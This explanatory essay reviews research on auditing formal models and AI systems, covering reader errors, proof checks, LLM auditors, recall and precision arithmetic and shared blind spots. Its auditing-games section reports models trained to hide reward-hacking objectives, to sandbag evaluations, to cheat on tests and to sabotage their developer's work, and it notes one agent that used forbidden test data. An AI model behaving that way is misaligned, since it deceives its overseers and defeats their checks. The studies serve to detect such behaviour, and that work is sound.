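People who can see how a model works may also be slower to notice its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with help from a simple model. Some participants saw how the model worked, for instance that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the workings.

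People who saw the workings of a model with two inputs were better at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow it any more closely when it was right, and in three of the experiments they were worse at correcting a large mistake. The main test case was a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, and people who couldn't see how the model reached that price made estimates further from it.

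The researchers suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. The difference disappeared when people made their own estimates before seeing the model, and essentially disappeared when a message warned them about the unusual mix of rooms. Auditors could easily adopt the first approach by writing down what they expect a model to contain before they open it.

These participants were members of the public correcting single predictions, which is quite different from auditing a model. The researchers' own work was closer to an audit, and being able to read the model helped them try to make it fail. They came up with the three-bathroom apartment after seeing in the equation how much weight it gave to bathrooms. They write that this kind of analysis would have been more difficult with a black box.

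### A careful reader and a proof

To prove something about a specification, a person or program has to work with what it literally means, so a proof attempt may catch errors that a reader misses. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared proof attempts with reading on 300 programming problems. For each problem, AI models had written a specification in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Each specification defined a correct answer twice, as a logical statement and as a test that a computer could run.

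AI agents tried to prove that the two versions always agree. Separately, one of the researchers compared every specification with the original problem description, without using AI. Together, the review and the proof attempts found 14 errors in the specifications. The review alone found nine, the proof attempts alone found two, and both found the other three.

All nine errors that only the reader found were in specifications that had passed the proof. If both versions contain the same misunderstanding, they agree, and the proof succeeds. The reservoir proof likewise succeeded without the gate.

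One of the two errors that the reader missed was in a clause of this form:

$$\forall i,\; i<n \rightarrow A \leftrightarrow B.$$

An experienced reader saw nothing wrong with a specification containing $i<n\rightarrow A\leftrightarrow B$, which looks like a statement that $A$ and $B$ agree for every $i$ below $n$. Lean groups the symbols as $(i<n\rightarrow A)\leftrightarrow B$. When $i$ is $n$ or more, the part in brackets is automatically true, so $B$ must also be true, however large $i$ gets. No answer could satisfy that, so the specification rejected every correct program.

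The reader caught three of the five errors that the proof attempts exposed. This is the closest the study comes to measuring how much a good reader misses, but it is based on five errors and one reader, who was also an author. In a second review, two experts checked 100 specifications written by the team's own models and found errors in 10. All the errors were missing restrictions on the inputs. The experts gave the same verdict on all 20 specifications that they both read.

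These reviewers seem to have done much better than the capture-the-flag players. Experience probably helped, but their task was also easier because they could compare each specification with a written description, clause by clause. An auditor of a river model has no complete description of the river to compare it with.

### Judging behaviour instead of formulas

The main reply to these results is that people shouldn't have to read formulas, because they are better at judging concrete behaviour. For example, the dam's operators will object at once if someone shows them a warning lamp that stays off during a flood.

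*Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (2024) uses the term *bad instance* for a case that a specification allows but its author didn't intend. Software can generate instances, but a person has to decide which are bad. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, recommend also including cases that the specification ought to allow, since these reveal rules that are too strict. People can also search for behaviours themselves. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), participants with no training in logic used an interface to build temporal queries about an agent and understood the results, though some struggled with parts of the syntax.

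Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, go further and build the formula from people's judgements:

1. A person labels a few *traces*, or sequences of events, as acceptable or unacceptable.
2. Software lists every formula up to a chosen size that agrees with those labels, and picks one of the shortest as its current guess.
3. It compares the guess with a rival formula and finds a trace that one accepts and the other rejects.
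4. The person labels that trace, and the software discards every formula that disagrees with the label.
5. The software repeats the comparison until no trace can separate the guess from any remaining rival.

In the example, a robot picks things up and delivers them. At one point the software's candidate formula requires every pickup to be followed at some time by a delivery. A rival formula also forbids another pickup in between. To distinguish between them, the software proposes the trace "pickup, pickup, deliver". The user rejects it, which eliminates the candidate. The software reaches the right formula after 16 labels if the user also gives a hint in ordinary language, and after 20 without the hint.

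Across 36 target formulas, the full method always found a formula equivalent to the right one. It needed about 16 labels on average when any sequence was possible, and between 12 and 13 in simulated environments such as a taxi service. Roy and Huang prove that it succeeds if the right formula is on the list, the software can always find a separating trace, and every label is correct.

Their "user" was a program that already knew the right formula and never made a mistake. If a real person mislabelled 5 per cent of traces at random, the chance of getting all 16 labels right would be $0.95^{16}$, or about 44 per cent. A single wrong label eliminates the right formula for good. The list of candidate formulas also grows very quickly. The largest target formulas had seven parts, such as events and operators. In one run with a limit of nine parts, the software generated 31.4 million formulas.

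Some evidence comes from *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), in which 27 people taught a robot to set a table. The robot made no mistakes in the tests afterwards, but what it had learned matched the intended formula only in part, with a median similarity of 0.83.

Agreement on random examples can hide this kind of gap. After learning a formula, Roy and Huang's software can check it on $P$ fresh random traces. If the formula disagrees with the user on more than a share $\ln(1/\delta)/P$ of such traces, the chance that it passes every check is at most $\delta$. With 60 checks and $\delta=0.05$, that share is 5 per cent. But when a faster version of the method learned 135 wrong formulas in the simulated environments, 60 checks exposed only 3 of them, and 300 checks exposed 21. The undetected wrong formulas differed from the right ones on at most 0.2 per cent of random behaviour.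 A planner might reach those cases much more often, because it doesn't behave randomly.

Some problems can't come up in these judgements because every trace is made from a fixed list of events. For example, if the list contains only pickups and deliveries, no trace can show a robot blocking a fire exit, so nobody gets a chance to object to it.

When the software shows only traces that could happen in a given environment, it also relies on someone's model of that environment. In the taxi simulation, a passenger can't arrive without first getting in, so the software never needs to learn whether the user requires that order. This is harmless if the simulation is right. But software using the reservoir model that omits the upstream gate would never show the operators a rise of 10 units an hour at full release, so it could not learn what they would want in that case.

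It is also easier to judge whether an outcome is acceptable than whether it is possible. The operators know they don't want a flood, but they can't tell from a trace whether 20 units an hour could ever come down the river unless one of them already knows about the gate.

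## How AI tools help people find errors in a model

People who check a formal model by reading it miss many of its errors, yet they are often confident in their review. An AI tool might read the model for them, point out parts to check more closely, or convert the model into a form that is easier to judge. Whether the tool helps depends on what share of the real errors it finds, how many false alarms it raises, and how much time people spend telling the two apart.

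Suppose a model of a hospital has 1,000 components, such as rules and constants, and 200 of them are wrong. A tool flags 300 components, including 160 of the wrong ones. Its *recall*, the share of the faults that it finds, is 160/200, or 80 per cent. Its *precision*, the share of its flags that are correct, is 160/300, or 53 per cent. If a person needs 15 minutes to check each component, checking the flagged ones takes 75 hours, while checking all 1,000 takes 250 hours. A tool that flagged every component would therefore save no time, even though its recall would be 100 per cent.

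Precision is fairly easy to measure because people can check each flag. To measure recall, they need the total number of faults, which nobody knows for a real model.

### Planted faults

Researchers often avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on stroke patients' records to predict death or disability. They then made 24 copies with one fault each. Some copies understated the risk for a group of patients. In others, a known risk factor lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it. In the rest, the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. This is close to an audit of a world model, although these models predict what happens to patients and not what a treatment would change.

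The language model GPT-6 Astra examined each of the 32 models three times. It couldn't see inside them, but it could make up patients and get the models' predictions for them. It found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, typically in about 15 minutes, and in 68 of those runs it listed the fault first.

Its precision was much worse. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60 per cent failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but tiny, such as the steps that any model built from decision trees will have. But 15 per cent of the checkable reports described something that the researchers couldn't find in the model. GPT-6 Astra also listed more problems for the clean models (17 on average) than for the faulty ones (10), so a long list of problems isn't evidence that a model is faulty. Liu and Yang suggest having a program test each reported problem on the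 model before a person reads it.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Most of these were large enough to change a patient's odds of dying by a factor of about 2.7, and the one that GPT-6 Astra missed was the smallest of the reversed risk factors. The prompt also named the three kinds of fault to look for, and a short script that the researchers wrote for those kinds found all 24 faults, so the experiment doesn't show how well a language model would find kinds that the prompt didn't name. Researchers also can't plant faults they haven't thought of. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) raises a similar doubt about behaviours that researchers deliberately train into language models, since a tool that helps find those may not help find behaviours that arise naturally.

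An accurate description of a model can still be a poor description of the world. GPT-6 Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships from the eight clean models. Of these, 11 per cent held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6 per cent for randomly chosen pairs of variables.

### Searching for counterexamples

The oldest kind of automated help is a search for a case that breaks a rule. For the reservoir, a program can treat each hour's inflow and release as unknowns and look for values that the model allows but that push the level above 100. If someone changes the starting level from 80 to 85, the search finds an inflow of 12 and a release of 10 in every hour. An operator can check by hand that these values bring the level to 101 after 8 hours.

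Searching for violations that should exist is also useful. If the outlet stays shut for 8 hours while 12 units an hour flow in, the level should pass 100. A search of the program that a language model had repaired by capping the level at 100 would find no such violation, which would expose the mistake.

Language models can run this kind of search on statements that are too open-ended for older software. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 published papers into Lean by hand, and reviewed every translation in depth. They then asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to look for mistakes, and suggested testing special cases and trying to disprove the statements. These audits found mistakes in 11 of the 50 reviewed translations.

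In seven other cases the translation was fine but the published theorem was missing an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one theorem bounds a positive number above by a multiple of $\log \ell$, which is impossible when $\ell=1$ because $\log 1=0$. The intended condition was $\ell\ge 2$. Expert readers supply such conditions without noticing, which makes the omissions hard for them to find.

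Nobody planted these errors, so the doubts about artificial faults don't apply. But the study's recall can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many errors remain. By October 2026, other groups had submitted computer-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 statements, and no further mistakes had been found. A proof rules out mistakes that make a statement false, but not mistakes that make it trivially true.

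An auditor of a river model has no paper to compare it with, but could ask a language model what would have to be true for the inflow never to exceed 12. The answer might well list tributaries, storm drains and upstream gates, which would give the auditor a reason to ask about the gate.

### Questions about a plain-language version

A nurse who can't read a program might spot an error at once in an English description of what the program does, as long as the description is right. Erata, Zhou and Huan (2026), in *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment*, developed a way to test such descriptions, for use when companies replace old software:

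1. A language model reads the program and writes a question with its answer. In their example, the question is which base discount applies to an order of exactly 1,000, and the code gives 15 per cent.
2. A separate call to the language model answers the same question from the description alone.
3. Another call compares the two answers. If the description gives 20 per cent, it has the boundary wrong, and if it gives no answer, something is missing.
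4. The language model edits the description to fix the problems, and the process starts again with new questions.

The researchers tried this on 15 programs from a credit-card system. Over seven rounds, agreement on a separate set of 911 questions rose from 59 to 89 per cent. But when an expert checked 30 of the edits against the code, 5 had introduced incorrect claims. The comparisons were also unreliable at first, with 93 of 120 verdicts correct on the original descriptions and 109 of 120 on the final ones.

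Edits that break things limit how good the description can get. Let $F$ be the share of questions on which the description agrees with the code, $\pi$ the share of wrong answers that one round of edits repairs, and $r$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The score stops improving when repairs and new errors balance:

$$\pi(1-F)=rF,\qquad\text{so}\qquad F=\frac{\pi}{\pi+r}.$$

In the last round on 13 of the programs, the edits fixed 19 of 51 wrong answers and broke 21 of 734 right ones. That gives a repair rate of $\pi\approx 0.37$ and a damage rate of $r\approx 0.029$, and the score levels off at about 93 per cent. Most answers were already right by then, so even a low damage rate cancelled out the repairs.

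A description can also be too short to be useful. On a larger system, an extra round of summarising cut agreement from 86 to 43 per cent, mainly because it left out behaviour that the longer version described. At the other extreme, GPT-6 Astra wrote readable approximations of the stroke models that were very accurate but had a median of 128 terms, more than most doctors would want to read.

### Checking a model in parts

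Splitting a large model into parts lets people check each part separately, but then they also have to check that the parts fit together. Suppose one team models the river's catchment and another models the reservoir. The catchment team guarantees that inflow averages no more than 12 units an hour over a day. The reservoir team assumes that inflow never exceeds 12 units in any hour. Eight hours at 20 units and sixteen at 8 would satisfy the guarantee, since $160+128=24\times 12$, but a reservoir that starts at 80 would be full after 2 hours. A program can catch this mismatch if both teams write down the period their limit covers.

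*FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) builds this kind of checking into a system that translates mathematical documents into Lean. The language model lists the parts of the original theorem before it is given the Lean version. Software then divides both versions into objects, assumptions and conclusions, and the language model pairs them up. If the original assumes $x>0$ and $x<1$ but the Lean version has only $x>0$, the second assumption has no match, which reveals the omission. Fixed rules, rather than the language model, then turn the comparison into a grade. The theorem gets the lowest grade of any of its parts, so one bad part lowers the grade even if the other 19 are perfect.

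The researchers compared this with simply asking the same language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whether two versions matched. They used 300 translated statements that experts had labelled, then relabelled them by a stricter standard:

| Labels | Method | Faulty statements missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 150 faulty | Direct question | 27 | 8 |
| Original, 150 faulty | Fyan | 19 | 39 |
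| Stricter, 206 faulty | Direct question | 75 | 0 |
| Stricter, 206 faulty | Fyan | 46 | 10 |

Fyan's rules encode the stricter standard, so the original labels probably give the fairer comparison. On those labels, Fyan missed 8 fewer faults but raised 31 more false alarms. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed fault is at least four times as bad as a false alarm.

Zhao and colleagues argue that missing a faulty statement does far more harm than flagging a correct one. After a false alarm, the software just rewrites the statement. If a faulty statement gets through, later theorems build on it and nothing checks it again. Errors in a world model spread in the same way. In a model of a reservoir, for example, an error in the inflow affects every proof about the reservoir. But in a hospital, a false alarm would take up a doctor's time, so an audit there has to raise fewer of them.

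### People working with an audit tool

In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) measured how much an AI assistant helps people find errors. DiscoveryAgent is a system that carries out research projects and keeps a structured record of every step. The researchers had it write a paper on one of its projects, planted false statements in it, and gave eight people an hour to find errors. Four had the paper and the code. The other four also had the full record and an AI agent that could search it, answer questions and rerun analyses.

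| | Paper and code | With record and AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Findings submitted | 21 | 33 |
| Findings that matched a planted error | 1 | 14 |

The gap is very large, but eight people is a tiny sample. The second group also had more material, so the agent may not account for the whole gap. A test without people suggests that the record helps a lot. An AI auditor looking for 25 altered claims among 50 scored an F1 (the balance of recall and precision) of 0.965 with the record, but only 0.268 with the report alone. A world model that keeps the source of each number would presumably be easier to audit for the same reason.

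The agent also helped find a fault that nobody had planted. It traced some suspicious predictions to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded despite instructions to avoid it. The agent also made mistakes. In one session, it reported a numerical error but withdrew the claim after a participant pointed to a figure in the paper.

In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026), 71 students tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 minutes without. With help, the average success rate of their attacks rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent. Thirty students did better with help, six did worse, and 35 did not succeed either way. This is one of the larger studies of how people use such tools, but because it tested a chatbot's behaviour, it gives little evidence of how people would read a world model.

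One tool suggested attacks, which the students treated as optional, and 21 of them ignored the tool completely. The students mostly agreed with another tool, which flagged failures in the chatbot's replies. It flagged 275 of 310 replies, although only 51 of the 310 attacks succeeded by the study's own measure. Students still chose the same category of failure as the tool for 264 of the 275. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted to spending little time thinking when the AI was helping.

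A tool that suggests where to look therefore seems safer than one that gives a verdict. If a tool must give verdicts, auditors could write down their own first, as people did in one version of the apartment-price experiment described earlier.

### Auditing games

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a hidden flaw into a language model and another team tries to find it without being told what it is. The flaw is in the model's behavior, so these games test tools for looking inside trained networks more than tools for checking equations or programs.

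Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit biases in the programs that score language models' answers, and to hide that it was doing so. For instance, if those programs favoured answers that recommended films, the model would add a film recommendation. Four teams of people investigated the model, and three found its hidden objective.

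Some of the methods from that game have turned out to be fragile. One method had the language model continue a text about an assistant that behaved strangely, and this brought up the biases in 11.4 per cent of samples. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, trained a different language model in a similar way and found that the same method almost never worked on it. They did find a sparse autoencoder feature that was active when the model exploited a bias. But they already knew what they were looking for and ran no game, so they couldn't tell whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't know.

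Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people can't forget the answer once they've learned it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect AI systems that hide their abilities during evaluations. They had ten models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate a detection rate. Several techniques looked promising, but the researchers caution that they tried these only after they knew which models were hiding abilities.

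An AI agent can replace the human team and play the game hundreds of times. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country or a habit of flattery. Using only ordinary chat, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool raised that to 58.0 per cent. It used a second language model to write many different opening passages, which the model being tested then continued as plain text.

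Tools for examining the network's internals did worse overall. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on average, though they helped in some cases. With a sparse autoencoder, the agent detected one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. With the text-continuation tool, it detected the bias in 15. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points.

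The agent sometimes missed a problem even when it had the right evidence. One model cheated on programming tests, and the sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by today's standards, and a stronger model might have made better use of the clue.

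Summaries can also lose evidence. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations and wrote a report on each version, but its reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who read the most suspicious conversations identified all five versions correctly within two hours.

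The clues were in the individual conversations, but averaging obscured them. An AI summary of a 4,000-line world model could obscure one dangerous rule in the same way, so the summary needs to list the worst problems instead of averaging them. These saboteurs also made no effort to hide, so the result covers only a fairly easy case.

### When the builder and the auditor make the same mistakes

The hospital model has 1,000 components, of which 200 are wrong. An AI auditor that catches 80 per cent of the wrong components finds 160. If people repair all 160 correctly, 40 components are still wrong, or 4 per cent of the model.

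Now suppose that the AI system that wrote the model and the one that audits it share a blind spot, and that half the faults lie inside it. The auditor misses all 100 of those and catches 80 of the other 100, leaving 120 faults, or 12 per cent of the model. In general, if a share $p$ of the components are wrong, the auditor catches a share $c$ of the faults it is able to see, and a share $b$ of the faults lie in the blind spot, the share of the model that is still wrong afterwards is

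$$p\,\big[\,b+(1-b)(1-c)\,\big].$$

With $p=0.2$, $c=0.8$ and $b=0.5$, this gives $0.2\times 0.6=0.12$. The audit with the blind spot also reports half as many faults, which makes the model look better even though three times as many faults remain.

Careless repairs add new faults. If AI edits introduced errors as often as they did in the credit-card descriptions (5 in 30), 160 repairs would create about 27 faults. Even without a blind spot, that would leave about 67 faults instead of 40.

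Running the same auditor again might not find more faults. If two audits each missed 20 per cent of the faults independently, together they would miss only 4 per cent. But when GPT-6 Astra audited each of 24 stroke models three times, all three runs found the planted fault in the same 23 models and missed it in the other one.

The Fyan experiment gives a rough idea of how much two auditors can share. Both methods used the same language model. By the stricter labels, Fyan missed 46 of the 206 faulty statements and the direct question missed 75. If their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss about 17:

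$$206\times\frac{46}{206}\times\frac{75}{206}\approx 17.$$

The published counts imply that both methods missed the same 32 errors. Combining them still helped, since 32 is fewer than 46, but much less than it would have with independent auditors.

Shared misses also spoil a clever way of estimating how many faults are left. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of the next catch have marks. With two auditors, the estimate is the number that the first found, times the number that the second found, divided by the number that both found. Here that gives

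$$\frac{160\times 131}{117}\approx 179$$

faulty statements. The two methods had found 174 between them, so a team relying on this estimate would expect about 5 more. There were 32.

One remedy is to audit with a language model from a different developer, as Browning and colleagues did. Erata and colleagues used Claude Opus both to write and to score the credit-card descriptions, so the gain of 32 percentage points over three rounds of revision might have come partly from Opus agreeing with itself. When they scored the revisions again with Qwen and GPT-OSS, the gains were 26 and 27 points, so most of the improvement remained. But different language models learn from much of the same text, and Erata and colleagues warn that errors common to all of them could persist.

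A program that contains no language model, such as the script for the stroke models or Fyan's fixed rules, is less likely to share a language model's blind spots. Such programs find only the kinds of fault they were written to find, so they work best alongside a language model that can propose other checks.

Comparing models that builders wrote separately can expose mistakes that only one of them made. Software can search for a situation where the models give different predictions, and someone who knows the domain can judge which prediction, if any, is right. But the search can't reveal anything that all the models leave out. Two builders who work from the same incomplete notes are likely to leave out the same things, even if one is a human and the other is an AI.

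An auditor with different evidence has a better chance of finding the error. The river operator's maintenance records, for example, would probably help more in finding the upstream gate than a second AI auditor reading the same log.
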